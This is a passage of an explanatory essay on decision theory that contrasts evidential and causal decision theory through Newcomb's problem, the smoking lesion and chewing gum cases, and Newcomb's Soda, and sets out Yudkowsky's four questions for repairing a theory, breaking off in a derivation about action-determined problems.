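# Repairing broken decision theories: from the problems a theory solves to a wider class

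## Decision theories and the problems that divide them

Decision theory is the study of how an agent ought to choose, given what it believes and wants. *A* decision theory is a particular rule that ranks the available acts based on those beliefs and wants. Two such rules dominate the philosophical literature. Evidential decision theory (EDT) ranks an act by the outcomes you should expect on learning that you did it. Causal decision theory (CDT) ranks it by the outcomes you should expect it to cause. The two rankings are identical for most everyday choices, but they differ in a family of thought experiments that philosophers have argued about since 1969. In those cases, many people think that one rule or the other picks the wrong act. One response is to repair the rule, and in 2010 Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute condensed a method of repair into four questions.

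### Acts, states and outcomes

A decision problem starts with a list of *acts* you could perform and a list of *states*, the ways the world might be that bear on how your act turns out. Put one act together with one state and you have an *outcome*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates this with an umbrella, which you can take or leave before you know whether it will rain:

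| | It rains | It does not rain |
|---|---|---|
| Take umbrella | encumbered, dry | encumbered, dry |
| Leave umbrella | wet | free, dry |

A *utility* measures how much you value an outcome. Suppose you give 8 to being free and dry, 5 to being encumbered and dry, and 0 to being wet. An act's *expected utility* is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by how probable you think that outcome is. If you put the chance of rain at 40%, taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5, because you end up encumbered and dry whether or not it rains. Leaving it has an expected utility of 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 8 = 4.8, so you take it. At a 30% chance of rain, leaving it has an expected utility of 5.6, so you leave it.

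This calculation used the same probability of rain for both acts. That is the simplest form of the rule, and it goes with the name of the statistician L. J. Savage, who gave it a classic treatment in 1954. In symbols:

EU(A) = Σ P(S) × u(A, S)

Here A is an act, P(S) is the probability of state S, u(A, S) is the utility of doing A in S, and Σ sums over all states.

The *dominance principle*, a close relative of Savage's rule, is that you should choose an act that dominates all the others. One act *dominates* another if it has the better outcome in every state, so the principle doesn't require probabilities. Savage's rule never conflicts with it, because if every number in one row is bigger than the number below it, and both rows get the same weights, the first row has the bigger total.

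### When the act changes the odds

Now take a student who is deciding whether to study for an exam. She would like to pass, and she would also like to have some fun. Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives her these utilities:

| | Will pass | Won't pass |
|---|---|---|
| Study | 1 | −8 |
| Don't study | 5 | −2 |

Not studying is better in both columns, by 4 if she is going to pass and by 6 if she isn't. Studying is wasted effort either way, so not studying dominates. Savage's rule gives the same result whatever fixed probability of passing she uses.

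This reasoning is bad because studying helps people pass exams. Say she is 90% confident of passing if she studies and 20% confident if she doesn't, so the two rows need different weights. Studying is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and not studying is worth 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6, so she should study. Paul Weirich opens *Causal Decision Theory* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2024) with the same student and draws the same conclusion, that a deliberating agent must allow for an act's influence on the probabilities of its outcomes.

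There is another way out, which keeps Savage's fixed weights and redraws the table. Replace "will pass" and "won't pass" with states that describe how the result *depends* on what she does. These probabilities match the ones she already had:

| | Passes either way (0.2) | Passes only if she studies (0.7) | Fails either way (0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study | 1 | 1 | −8 |
| Don't study | 5 | −2 | −2 |

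The totals come out at 0.1 and −0.6 again. The dominance argument has disappeared as well, because in the middle column studying is better.

So Savage's rule is sound only when the act doesn't affect the states. *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory* (Joyce 1999) describes a result by the philosopher Allan Gibbard that makes this limit precise. Savage's expected utility matches the value CDT assigns to an act if the agent is certain what each act would bring about in each state, in every respect she cares about, and is also certain that the states do not depend on which act she performs. The student's original table fails the second condition.

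"Leaves alone" is ambiguous, though. It could mean that an act has no causal effect on a state, or that it carries no information about it. Schwarz locates the split between the two theories in this ambiguity. Requiring states that are causally independent of the acts gives CDT, while requiring states that are probabilistically independent of them gives EDT. The exam case doesn't require choosing between the two, since the redrawn columns are plausibly independent in both senses.

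### The two formulas

EDT has a version that works with any table, including the student's first one. It replaces each fixed weight with a conditional probability:

V(A) = Σ P(S | A) × u(A, S)

P(S | A) is the probability of S given A, or how likely you would think S is if you learned that you had done A. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey set out this theory in 1965. Its value V is often called news value because it measures how pleased you should be to learn that you had done A.

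CDT keeps fixed weights and is choosy about the states. David Lewis's *Causal decision theory* (1981) defends a version that is now standard:

U(A) = Σ P(K) × u(A, K)

Each K is what Lewis called a *dependency hypothesis*, a maximally specific account of how the things you care about do and don't depend causally on what you do now. The three columns of the redrawn exam table are simplified examples. If the result under a hypothesis depends partly on chance, u(A, K) is an average over the possible results. You don't know which K is true, so you weight each by its probability. You use the same probabilities for every act because, by definition, your acts don't affect which K is true.

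It takes two lines to show when the theories agree. Apply EDT's formula with the dependency hypotheses as the states, and suppose that the act is no evidence about them, so that P(K | A) = P(K) for every K:

V(A) = Σ P(K | A) × u(A, K)

= Σ P(K) × u(A, K) = U(A)

That covers the umbrella, the exam and nearly everything else. The theories can disagree only when your act is evidence about the causal set-up you are in, beyond its effect on that set-up. Even the exam could be such a case. If most students who choose to study would have passed anyway, then finding yourself studying is evidence that you are in the "passes either way" column, and EDT assigns studying a benefit that studying doesn't produce.

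Computer scientists draw the same distinction with causal graphs, diagrams whose arrows run from causes to effects. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) describes an EDT agent as *conditioning* on the act and a CDT agent as *intervening* on it. Conditioning lets information flow backwards from the act to its causes, while intervening cuts the arrows leading into the act, so only its effects count.

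### Newcomb's problem

The most famous disagreement comes from a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised in 1960 and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. You face a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). Yesterday a predictor forecast your choice. She put the million in the opaque box if she forecast one-boxing and left it empty otherwise. You know all this, and that her forecasts are right 90% of the time, whichever choice people make.

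| | Million in the opaque box | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Let utility equal dollars. Under EDT, your own choice is strong evidence about the forecast, so the weights differ by row:

- One box: 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $0 = $900,000
- Both boxes: 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000

An EDT agent takes one box because doing so has a much higher expected payoff. The two choices have equal expected payoffs when the predictor's accuracy is 0.5005, so the agent would still take one box if the predictor were only slightly more accurate than a coin flip.

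Under CDT, the predictor has already acted and nothing you do now changes what is in the box. If p is your probability that the million is there, taking one box is worth $1,000,000 × p and taking both is worth $1,000,000 × p + $1,000. Taking both is worth $1,000 more whatever p is, so a CDT agent takes both. You could also get this answer from the table by dominance, without the arithmetic.

The puzzle lasts because each calculation seems fine on its own. Martin Gardner's *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974), a *Scientific American* column, printed Nozick's replies to readers who had written in with solutions. Of the first 148 letters, 89 favored taking one box and 37 favored taking both, while most of the rest called the set-up impossible or contradictory. Many one-boxers objected that dominance reasoning assumes that the states are probabilistically independent of the acts, and here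 they aren't. Nozick had considered and rejected that diagnosis in 1969. In his view, dominance reasoning fails when your act *influences* the state, as in the exam, but not when it only changes your opinion about the state.

Another argument for two-boxing does not rely on dominance. A friend who has seen inside the opaque box and wants you to do well will hope you take both boxes if it is full, and will hope so even more if it is empty. You already know what she would advise, so Schwarz asks why you should wait for her to say it. Some two-boxers prefer to rely on arguments like this one. In *Why Take Both Boxes?* (2017), Spencer and Wells argue that the causal version of the dominance principle is false in general, but they still defend two-boxing.

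Predictors of this kind are science fiction, but other problems have the same structure. Two suspects who think alike, each deciding in isolation whether to confess, are in much the same position, because each one's choice is evidence of the other's but has no effect on it. For Weirich, the essential feature is that an inferior act is correlated with a good state that the act does nothing to bring about.

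### The smoking lesion and the chewing gum

EDT recommends one-boxing in Newcomb's problem, but many one-boxers reject it because of the *smoking lesion problem*. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes an imaginary world where smoking doesn't cause cancer. Instead, some people have a lesion that makes them love smoking, and 99% of them get a fatal lung cancer, compared with 1% of people without the lesion. You would enjoy smoking, but you can't tell whether you have the lesion, and you must decide whether to smoke. An EDT agent abstains because smoking is evidence of the lesion. Since smoking doesn't cause the lesion, a CDT agent smokes, and nearly everyone agrees with CDT here.

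Smoking is an awkward choice of example. Altair (2013), in *A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems*, points out that readers know perfectly well that smoking causes cancer, and that this makes it hard to consult one's intuitions about the decision rule alone. A version with chewing gum avoids the problem and is also harsher on EDT. Suppose a gene gives people a taste for gum and also makes them prone to a deadly throat abscess. Gum itself offers a little protection. The death rates look like this:

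| | Gene present | Gene absent |
|---|---|---|
| Chew gum | 89% die | 8% die |
| Don't chew | 99% die | 11% die |

Whether or not you have the gene, you are safer chewing. But most chewers have the gene and most abstainers lack it. To put numbers on that, say 90% of chewers carry it and 10% of abstainers do, and that you have no other evidence about yourself. EDT's weights then produce these probabilities of death:

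- Chew: 0.9 × 89% + 0.1 × 8% = 80.9%
- Don't chew: 0.1 × 99% + 0.9 × 11% = 19.8%

An EDT agent who wants to live therefore turns down the gum, which raises her risk of dying by ten percentage points if she has the gene and three if she doesn't. A CDT agent uses the same probability of having the gene in both rows. If that probability is 50%, for example, her risk of death is 48.5% if she chews and 55% if she doesn't, so she chews, as she would at any other probability.

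Nozick described a case of this kind in the Gardner column. A man knows that one of two men was his father. One of them carried a dominant gene for a disease that kills in the mid-thirties, and the same gene gives people scholarly inclinations. The son would prefer an academic career, but he becomes a baseball player because he reasons that choosing academia would be a sign that he has the gene. Nozick called this reasoning "perfectly wild", since the man's choice of career does not affect who his father was. He thought the case supported two-boxing, but he warned that you can't settle a hard case just by finding a clear one that resembles it, because whatever makes the hard case hard might also change its answer.

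The philosopher Ellery Eells worked out a reply for EDT, known as the *tickle defence*. Suppose the gene works by giving you a craving for gum. You can notice the craving before you choose, and chewing then gives you no further evidence about the gene, because among people with the same craving, chewers are no more likely than abstainers to carry it. So P(K | A) equals P(K), the formulas agree, and the EDT agent chews.

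This is a good answer for agents who know their own desires and act on them. Lewis and others replied that some agents don't, and that a theory of rational choice should give the right advice for them too. The answer also raises a problem for anyone who favors EDT because it recommends one-boxing. If the predictor based her forecast on your beliefs and desires, and you know what they are, then your choice adds no evidence about the forecast either. EDT then recommends taking both boxes, a result Eells was happy with.

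Neither theory matches what many people want to do in the two problems, which is to take one box and chew the gum. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an agent who makes the corresponding choices in their version, one-boxing and smoking, would also get the most utility on average. Neither theory recommends this combination because the two problems look the same under either formula. In each, something you can't now affect determines whether you get the big prize, your act is evidence about it, and you can take a small sure gain. Gibbard and William Harper concluded in 1978 that a rational agent has to treat the two cases the same way.

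### What "broken" means

Calling a decision theory broken on a problem means that it gives a consistent answer, but one that looks wrong or leaves the agent worse off.

Whether an act "looks wrong" is partly a matter of judgement. Altair acknowledges that the correct act is the one that maximizes expected utility, but that people judge which act that is partly by intuition, and that the purpose of a formal theory is to match educated intuition. The judgement in the chewing-gum case is about as firm as such judgements get, because the table of death rates supports it.

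A CDT agent in Newcomb's problem usually leaves with $1,000. An EDT agent can lose money in a different way, which Schwarz traces to the philosopher Brian Skyrms. Suppose that before the agent chooses, the predictor threatens to show her what is in the opaque box unless she pays $100,000. An EDT agent knows that once she has seen the contents, her choice will no longer be evidence about them, and she will take both boxes. If the predictor is equally good at foreseeing this, refusing to pay is evidence that the opaque box is empty. Refusing is then worth $101,000 by the earlier sum, while paying and then taking one box is worth $800,000. So she pays $100,000 to avoid learning a fact that matters to her choice. A CDT agent would take both boxes with or without the information, so she wouldn't pay.

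People disagree about which of these answers are failures. Most causal decision theorists accept that they will probably get $1,000 in Newcomb's problem but maintain that taking both boxes is still rational, so they don't think the problem shows that CDT needs repair.

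## Four questions for repairing a decision theory

Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, wanted a theory that takes one box in Newcomb's problem and still chews the gum. The theory in that manuscript did not last. LessWrong's *Timeless Decision Theory*, an encyclopedia entry on the forum where much of this work appeared, lists it as replaced by functional decision theory. But the manuscript also describes a way of looking for such theories, and you can try it on any theory that seems to fail on some problem. Take an agent who uses the theory and ask:

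1. What decision algorithm would this agent prefer to its own?
2. Which class of problems does the old theory solve?
3. What wider class contains those problems and the new one as well?
4. What algorithm solves the whole of the wider class?

An *algorithm* here is any procedure that takes a description of a problem and returns a choice. Every decision theory is an algorithm, and so is the rule "pick whichever option comes first in the alphabet".

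The exam problem is a small worked example. The student who followed Savage's rule would do better with an algorithm that made her study. The old class contains the problems where acts don't affect the states, so a natural wider class also includes problems where they do. EDT and CDT both handle the exam and match Savage's rule when the act has no bearing on the states, so the last question has two rival answers even in this easy case.

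### Plans the agent won't carry out

The first question is about an agent finding fault with its own way of choosing. The economist Gianna Lotito traces the study of one version of this in economics to Robert Strotz. In 1956, Strotz described a consumer who makes the best plan he can for his future spending and then departs from it, even though his wants and means turn out just as he expected.

An agent who avoids this is *dynamically consistent*. In *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, Schwarz (2021) defines dynamic consistency as the condition that a plan is rationally choosable if and only if it is rationally implementable. A plan is choosable if an agent who could settle the whole sequence of acts at the start could rationally choose it. It is implementable if, at each point along the way, the agent could rationally do what the plan says.

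Yudkowsky illustrates the failure with a switch, using a pattern of preferences that the economist Maurice Allais made famous. Many people prefer a certain $24,000 to a 33-in-34 chance of $27,000, but many of them also prefer a 33% chance of $27,000 to a 34% chance of $24,000. The switch could be part of a game that has a 34% chance of continuing at noon and otherwise ends with no prize. If the game continues, the switch determines what you get five minutes later. Setting A pays $24,000, and setting B gives you a 33-in-34 chance of $27,000.

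Before noon, A is a 34% chance of $24,000 and B is a 33% chance of $27,000, so you pay a penny to move the switch to B. The game continues past noon, and A is now a certain $24,000, so you pay another penny to move the switch back. You have spent two cents and the switch is where it started, which you could have predicted.

Someone who maximizes expected utility can't fall into this. Give getting nothing a utility of 0. Preferring B before noon means that

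0.33 × u($27,000) > 0.34 × u($24,000)

and dividing both sides by 0.34 gives

(33/34) × u($27,000) > u($24,000)

which is a preference for B after noon.

Ulysses also expected to abandon his plan, so he had his sailors tie him to the mast before they reached the Sirens. But the song was going to change what he wanted, so you can't learn much about his rule for choosing from his case. You can test a decision theory this way only if the agent's desires stay fixed over time.

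CDT fails the test in Newcomb's problem if the agent hears about the game early enough. Suppose she learns on Monday that the predictor will examine her on Tuesday and offer her the boxes on Wednesday. On Monday she wants to bind herself to take one box, because doing so would cause the predictor to put the million in. If she can't bind herself, she takes both boxes on Wednesday. Yudkowsky's earlier blog post *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* (2008) points out that causal decision theorists agree you should precommit if you get the chance. It adds that a program able to rewrite its own code could do so easily.

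Schwarz, who defends CDT, thinks dynamic inconsistency need not be a defect. He discusses a case from Arif Ahmed, *Newcomb Insurance*, in which your desires don't change and you get no new information. The transparent box is empty, and the opaque one holds $100 if a very reliable predictor forecast that you would take only that box. After you choose, but before you see inside, you must bet on whether the forecast was right. Betting that it was right wins $25 or loses $75, and betting that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25.

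| | Forecast: one box | Forecast: both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet "right" | $125 | −$75 |
| One box, bet "wrong" | $75 | $75 |
| Both boxes, bet "right" | $25 | $25 |
| Both boxes, bet "wrong" | $175 | −$25 |

When the time comes to bet, you trust the predictor, so you bet "right". But taking one box and betting "right" is worse in both columns than taking both and betting "wrong", and taking both and betting "right" is worse in both columns than taking one and betting "wrong". A CDT agent who could choose a whole plan at the start would reject both plans that end in a bet on "right", but she will carry out one of them.

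Schwarz answers that the agent could never choose the whole plan. At each stage she controls only what she does then, and she should treat her later acts like another person's. Similarly, two prisoners who both confess could have done better by both staying silent, but neither could have brought that about alone. This reply is serious, but it implies that a CDT agent can see a better plan and have no way to follow it. Such an agent has a use for a different algorithm, whether or not she has reasoned badly.

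### Wishing for a different algorithm

Yudkowsky's own, broader test is whether an agent is *reflectively consistent*, meaning that it does not wish it had a different decision algorithm. Abram Demski restates the idea in *Understanding Trust* (2025), saying that a decision theory is in some sense inconsistent if it recommends switching to another.

An agent who expects to abandon a good plan can wish for an algorithm that would stick to it, so dynamic inconsistency leads to reflective inconsistency. The reverse doesn't hold, as the *Alphabetical Box* shows. In this case, a superintelligence inspects how you make decisions and gives a fortune only to agents who choose by alphabetical order. If you take the alphabetically correct option for some other reason, you get nothing.

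Precommitting to an act doesn't help here. You could commit in advance to the right option, take it, and still get nothing, because the prize depends on the procedure you use to decide. A CDT agent can keep the same preferences among the available acts throughout, never abandoning a plan, and still wish she were an alphabetizer. An EDT agent would wish the same, as would an agent using any better theory that someone might invent.

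This case doesn't show that all of these theories are faulty or that alphabetizing is correct. A second superintelligence could reward only agents who use reverse alphabetical order, and then the alphabetizers would envy them. For any algorithm, you can describe a being that rewards everyone except the agents who use it. If wishing for a different algorithm in one such case were enough to condemn a theory, no theory could survive.

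So the wish counts against a theory only on the right sort of problem, and we need a way to identify that sort. Yudkowsky made a first attempt in the 2008 post. The predictor in Newcomb's problem rewards people who take one box, however they arrived at that choice, whereas the alphabetical superintelligence rewards people for using a particular method of choosing. Yudkowsky calls problems of the first kind fair, and later made the idea precise by asking whether your outcome depends on anything about you besides your decisions. Many causal decision theorists would say that Newcomb's predictor also rewards irrationality, and that the line between fair and unfair problems should be drawn elsewhere.

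*Algorithm-dependent problems with self-modification*, another LessWrong post, explores the unfair problems. It describes a mother who will pay for your lunch if you alter yourself to be repulsed by eating animals, and who can tell whether you have done it. Like the alphabetical superintelligence, she rewards something other than a choice of food. The post suggests that it isn't too hard to work out which algorithms do best on one problem of this kind, but it gives no general rule for all of them.

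### Abby and the universal alphabetizer

Asking an agent with a faulty algorithm which algorithm it would prefer is circular, because the faulty algorithm produces the answer. Yudkowsky's character Abby shows that asking can still work. Abby chooses well unless she has exactly four options. Suppose, for example, that she then takes the option that comes first alphabetically.

Abby later considers whether to keep this algorithm or replace it with one that handles four options like any other number. This choice has only two options, so the part of her algorithm that works can handle it. She notices that she will otherwise keep losing out on four-option problems, so she replaces the algorithm without needing anyone else to give her a correct theory.

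She was lucky in how she framed the question, though. If she had listed four possible changes, the flaw in her decision theory would have affected her choice among them. If the list included "alter nothing", she would quite likely have picked that and kept the flawed theory. She could still have avoided this by first asking whether to shorten the list, which is a yes-or-no question.

A universal alphabetizer, who chooses alphabetically however many options there are, cannot escape in this way. Offered a choice among alphabetical, causal and evidential decision theory, she picks alphabetical decision theory because its name comes first. Reflection doesn't correct her flaw, because she judges her algorithm to be the right one. An agent's contentment with its algorithm therefore doesn't prove that the algorithm is good.

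The student with the fixed-weight table also has a flaw that lasts, though her case is less extreme than the alphabet example. If she uses the same table to choose between an algorithm that studies and one that doesn't, not studying still dominates, so she keeps the algorithm that doesn't study. To find the mistake, she would have to ask how studying affects her chances, and her table can't represent that effect.

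CDT falls between Abby and the alphabetizer. A CDT agent judges a change to her algorithm by what it would cause. If the predictor has not examined her yet, becoming a one-boxer would cause the million to be there, so she makes the change. If the predictor examined her last week, changing now would only lose her $1,000, so she stays as she is, though she may wish she had been a one-boxer all along. If she could rewrite herself, she would become an agent who takes one box if the predictor examines her after the rewrite and both boxes if it examined her before.

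Few people would call that patchwork a decision theory, since its choices depend on when an agent happened to think about the matter. The old theory misses that a forecast of the agent's choice can matter as much as the choice itself. Her preference points to this omission but doesn't supply a general rule for correcting it. The questions about classes are meant to help find one.

### Solving a class of problems

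In this method, a *class* of problems is all the problems that share some structural feature, such as "the acts don't affect the states". A theory solves a class if an agent who uses it does as well on every problem in the class as any agent with the same information could. A single problem where another algorithm does better shows that the theory doesn't solve the class.

The problems that the old theory gets right matter too, because a change that fixes a theory on one problem can easily break it on another. If all you knew about CDT was that it leaves people with $1,000 in Newcomb's problem, you might replace it with EDT, which wrongly recommends turning down the gum. To describe the class of problems that CDT solves, you have to identify what it does right in the gum case, and you can then check that the replacement does it too.

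The description also suggests where to look for the wider class. It usually has the form "your outcome depends on nothing about you except X", and you can widen the class by adding to X. For CDT, Yudkowsky starts with the acts you perform and adds the decisions that a predictor might foresee. The wider class has to include the problem that caused the trouble but exclude the Alphabetical Box. If X becomes "anything about you", the class contains both the alphabetical superintelligence and the reverse-alphabetical one, and no algorithm can do best on both.

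The new theory should reduce to the old one on the old class of problems, because if the old theory already does as well there as any algorithm can, a theory that chooses differently can at best tie. Reduction also explains why people trusted the old theory for so long, since most of the problems they met were in that class. Yudkowsky holds timeless decision theory to this standard and argues that it makes the same choices as CDT wherever only your acts matter.

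It also has to match Gloria, an imaginary agent in the manuscript who makes whichever decision has the best outcome when her outcome depends on what she decides. By construction, nobody outperforms her on those problems. Yudkowsky thinks she isn't general enough to answer the last of the four questions, and the reason is clearest in the reply to an easier way of solving a wider class.

### The lookup table

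If one theory solves one class of problems and a second theory solves another, then the rule "use the first theory on the first class and the second theory on the second" solves both. You can write this rule without understanding either class. Similarly, the rule "take one box in Newcomb's problem, and otherwise do what CDT says" could repair CDT in one line. If that counts as a repair, the four questions are trivial.

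Yudkowsky replies that the new algorithm must rest on simple general principles that are attractive in themselves. You should be able to see why someone would choose that way without looking at the list of problems the rule has to get right. The one-line repair fails this requirement because the only reason to accept its first clause is that it gives the answer you wanted.

A lookup table is also no practical help with a problem that lies between its entries. Yudkowsky's example is a mixed version of Newcomb's problem, in which there is a 10% chance that a perfect predictor filled the opaque box according to your choice and a 90% chance that someone filled it without regard to you. To use the table, you would have to classify this as either Newcomb's problem or not, but it isn't clearly either.

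An agent with a general rule can just do the sum. Let q be the chance that the predictor filled the box, and let p be the chance that the million is there if somebody else did. Suppose her rule treats her choice as settling the forecast in the first case and as irrelevant to the contents in the second. The two options are then worth:

- One box: q × $1,000,000 + (1 − q) × p × $1,000,000
- Both boxes: q × $1,000 + (1 − q) × (p × $1,000,000 + $1,000)

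When we subtract the second line from the first, most terms cancel, and one-boxing is better by q × $1,000,000 − $1,000. That is $99,000 at q = 10% and $899,000 at q = 90%. She should take both boxes only if the chance that she is dealing with the predictor is below one in a thousand. Adding this mixture to the table as a new entry would still leave out infinitely many others, and working out the entry for each would require the rule that the table was supposed to replace.

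People judge differently which principles are "attractive in themselves". A causal decision theorist, for example, may see no appeal in a rule that treats a choice as settling a forecast made yesterday. But the requirement does exclude rules that people would defend only by pointing to their results.

### Testing theories one case at a time

Philosophers more often test a decision theory by describing a case, asking what it would be rational to do, and counting any other recommendation against the theory. Nozick's argument about the baseball player is of this sort, and so is the objection that it's absurd to turn down $1,000 when the other box is already full or empty.

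Yudkowsky distrusts arguments from absurdity, and the universal alphabetizer suggests why. She would find it absurd to choose a pear over an apple. An agent's sense of which choices are reasonable depends on how it chooses, so an intuition about a case may only repeat the old theory's verdict. The 2008 post proposes instead to look at which agents leave with the most money, develop a theory of what they have in common, and then revise our idea of a reasonable choice to fit that theory.

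Schwarz has applied the case-by-case test to functional decision theory, the successor to Yudkowsky's theory, and calls some of its recommendations insane. One of them is to leave the thousand behind in a version of Newcomb's problem where both boxes are transparent and you can see both the million and the thousand. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the resulting argument as an impasse in which each side holds to its own intuitions, and suggests that the two sides are trying to do different things.

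You still need intuition with the four questions, to decide which problems are fair and which principles are attractive. But a judgement about a whole class commits you to answers on thousands of problems, including ones you haven't thought of yet, so it's much harder to adjust that judgement to save a favorite answer. You may therefore have to accept a choice like the one with the transparent boxes, which you would never have accepted if you had seen that case first.

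## Newcomb's problem: from actions taken to decisions predicted

Yudkowsky drew the four questions from one repair, which replaces CDT with a theory that recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem. The repair answers a challenge that Nozick put to one-boxers in 1969. Nearly everyone agrees that the man who may have inherited a fatal gene should choose the career he prefers, because his choice can't change who his father was. Your choice can't change what is in the opaque box either, so Nozick asked what difference between the cases makes it right to follow dominance in the first and wrong in the second.

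### Looking for a difference

The size of the correlation can't be the answer, since we can imagine a gene that predicts careers as well as we like. Redrawing the table doesn't help either. Schmidtz and Wright (2008), in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, show how Newcomb's problem looks if the columns describe whether the predictor is right:

| | Predictor is right | Predictor is wrong |
|---|---|---|
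| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

Neither row dominates now, and if the left column has a 90% chance, one-boxing seems obviously best. But if we label the columns in the medical case "his career fits his genes" and "his career doesn't fit his genes", and give the left one a 90% chance, playing baseball looks like a way to stay healthy. Since this kind of table makes that reasoning look good too, we can't use it to explain why one-boxing is any better.

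Schmidtz and Wright think that a correlation between act and state matters only as evidence that the act influences the state. They illustrate this with John Calvin's claim that the devout go to heaven. If they go there because they are devout, you have a reason to be devout. If God chose them long ago, and an urge to be devout is only a side effect of his grace, you might as well enjoy yourself. Schmidtz and Wright would take both boxes if they knew that their choice had no bearing on the contents, but only one if they couldn't rule out some influence.

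Yudkowsky's objection to lookup tables requires a principled difference, and Nozick (1991) sets the same requirement for judges in *Decisions of Principle, Principles of Decision*. A judge who wants to depart from a line of precedents needs a principle that is plausible on its face and fits the new case and most of the old ones.

Nozick had mentioned a possible difference between the two cases in a note to the 1969 paper. An explanation of why the opaque box is full has to mention your act, at least as something the predictor believed you would do, whereas an explanation of why the man has the gene mentions his parents but not his career.

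Yudkowsky answers roughly that the box's contents depend on your decision, because the predictor worked it out and acted on it. If you were someone who decides to take both boxes, that box would probably be empty. The man's father, by contrast, would be the same even if the man were someone who decides to play baseball.

### Newcomb's Soda

The medical cases aren't ideal for testing this answer. Nozick noticed that *preferring* the academic life should be as strong a sign of the gene as choosing it, so the man already has the bad news before he decides. He has also had the gene since before he was born, so he couldn't have committed himself to a career before he had it. Yudkowsky's *Newcomb's Soda* avoids both difficulties.

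You are in a trial in which half of the participants, chosen at random, drink Chocolate Soda and the other half drink Vanilla Soda. You can't tell which one you drank. You then choose between chocolate and vanilla ice cream. Each soda produces a strong, unconscious desire for the matching flavor, which you can't detect by introspection. Everyone who drank Chocolate Soda will receive $1,000,000, and everyone who eats vanilla ice cream will receive $1,000. Of the earlier participants who ate chocolate ice cream, 90% had drunk Chocolate Soda, and of those who ate vanilla, 90% had drunk Vanilla Soda.

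| | Drank Chocolate Soda | Drank Vanilla Soda |
|---|---|---|
| Eat chocolate | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Eat vanilla | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

These are the payoffs from Newcomb's problem, with the same 90% correlation. An EDT agent therefore values chocolate at $900,000 and vanilla at $101,000, so she eats chocolate. The tickle defence can't lead her to choose vanilla, because she has no tickle to notice. A CDT agent eats vanilla, which is worth $1,000 more to her whatever probability she assigns to having drunk Chocolate Soda.

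Vanilla looks like the right choice here, because the random process has settled which soda you drank and eating chocolate would only cost you $1,000. The numbers match Newcomb's problem, but in the trial the soda influences your decision, whereas in Newcomb's problem the decision you are going to make influences the forecast.

We can see the difference by asking what an agent would commit to beforehand. Suppose that she can bind herself to a choice of boxes before the predictor examines her, and to a flavor before anyone hands her a soda. Suppose also that the predictor is just as accurate about people who have bound themselves. Because the random draw is still to come, committing to a flavor is no evidence about which soda she will get, so even an EDT agent gives each soda a 50% chance. The commitments then have these expected payoffs:

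| | Newcomb's problem | Newcomb's Soda |
|---|---|---|
| Commit to leaving the $1,000 | $900,000 | $500,000 |
| Commit to taking the $1,000 | $101,000 | $501,000 |

CDT and EDT both produce this table, so before the games start, both kinds of agent would commit to one box and vanilla, a combination that neither theory recommends later. If they have no way to bind themselves, the CDT agent will abandon the plan when she sees the boxes, and the EDT agent when she sees the ice cream.

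The two cases therefore differ in the way Nozick asked for. Being the sort of person who leaves the $1,000 behind is worth $799,000 in Newcomb's problem but costs $1,000 in the chocolate case. A two-boxer can accept this and still say that the best act today needn't be the one it was best to commit to yesterday, but she can't say that one-boxers have to eat chocolate.

### Why a weighted mix fails

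Yudkowsky uses the soda case against a compromise that Nozick proposed in 1993. Instead of choosing between the two theories, an agent would give some weight to each and add up the results. In the notation used for the two formulas, where V is an act's value under EDT and U its value under CDT, the rule is to maximize

D(A) = w × V(A) + (1 − w) × U(A)

where w is a number between 0 and 1. In Newcomb's problem, V favors one-boxing by $799,000 and U favors two-boxing by $1,000, so

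D(one box) − D(both boxes) = w × $799,000 − (1 − w) × $1,000

= w × $800,000 − $1,000

The agent takes one box if w is greater than 1/800. In Newcomb's Soda, V is $799,000 higher for chocolate and U is $1,000 higher for vanilla, so by the same sum she eats chocolate if w is greater than 1/800. For her to take one box and eat vanilla, w would have to be both above and below 1/800.

Letting w vary by problem, high for the boxes and low for the ice cream, would require a rule for setting it, and that rule alone would distinguish the cases.

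Nozick also thought decision theory should include *symbolic utility*, the value an act has because of what it stands for. In the 1991 lectures, he gives the example of people who fought duels to maintain their honor. A term for symbolic utility could separate the two problems if leaving $1,000 behind meant more to you in front of the boxes than in front of the ice cream. But it couldn't separate them for an agent who cares only about money, and one-boxers think she should take one box too.

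### What the mechanism may refer to

Yudkowsky uses the difference between the cases to define two classes of problems. The definitions limit what a problem's *mechanism*, the process that determines your outcome, may depend on.

A problem is *action-determined* if the mechanism depends on nothing about you except acts you have already performed. It can still include chance and circumstances you don't choose, such as the soda, as long as any other agent in your place would have been equally likely to face them.

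Your *decision-type* is the sort of choice you make in a given decision, whether or not you have made it yet. A problem is *decision-determined* if the mechanism depends on nothing about you except your decision-type.

| Problem | What the mechanism refers to | Action-determined? | Decision-determined? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's Soda | the flavor you eat | yes | yes |
| Newcomb's problem | the choice you were going to make, and the one you make | no | yes |
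| Alphabetical Box | the method by which you choose | no | no |

CDT does as well as any algorithm can on action-determined problems. To see why, let f(o | a) be the chance that the mechanism produces outcome o after act a. Since the mechanism responds only to the act, this chance is the same for every agent who performs it, whatever her reasons. Each act therefore has a single expected payoff:

E(a) = Σ f(o | a) × u(o)

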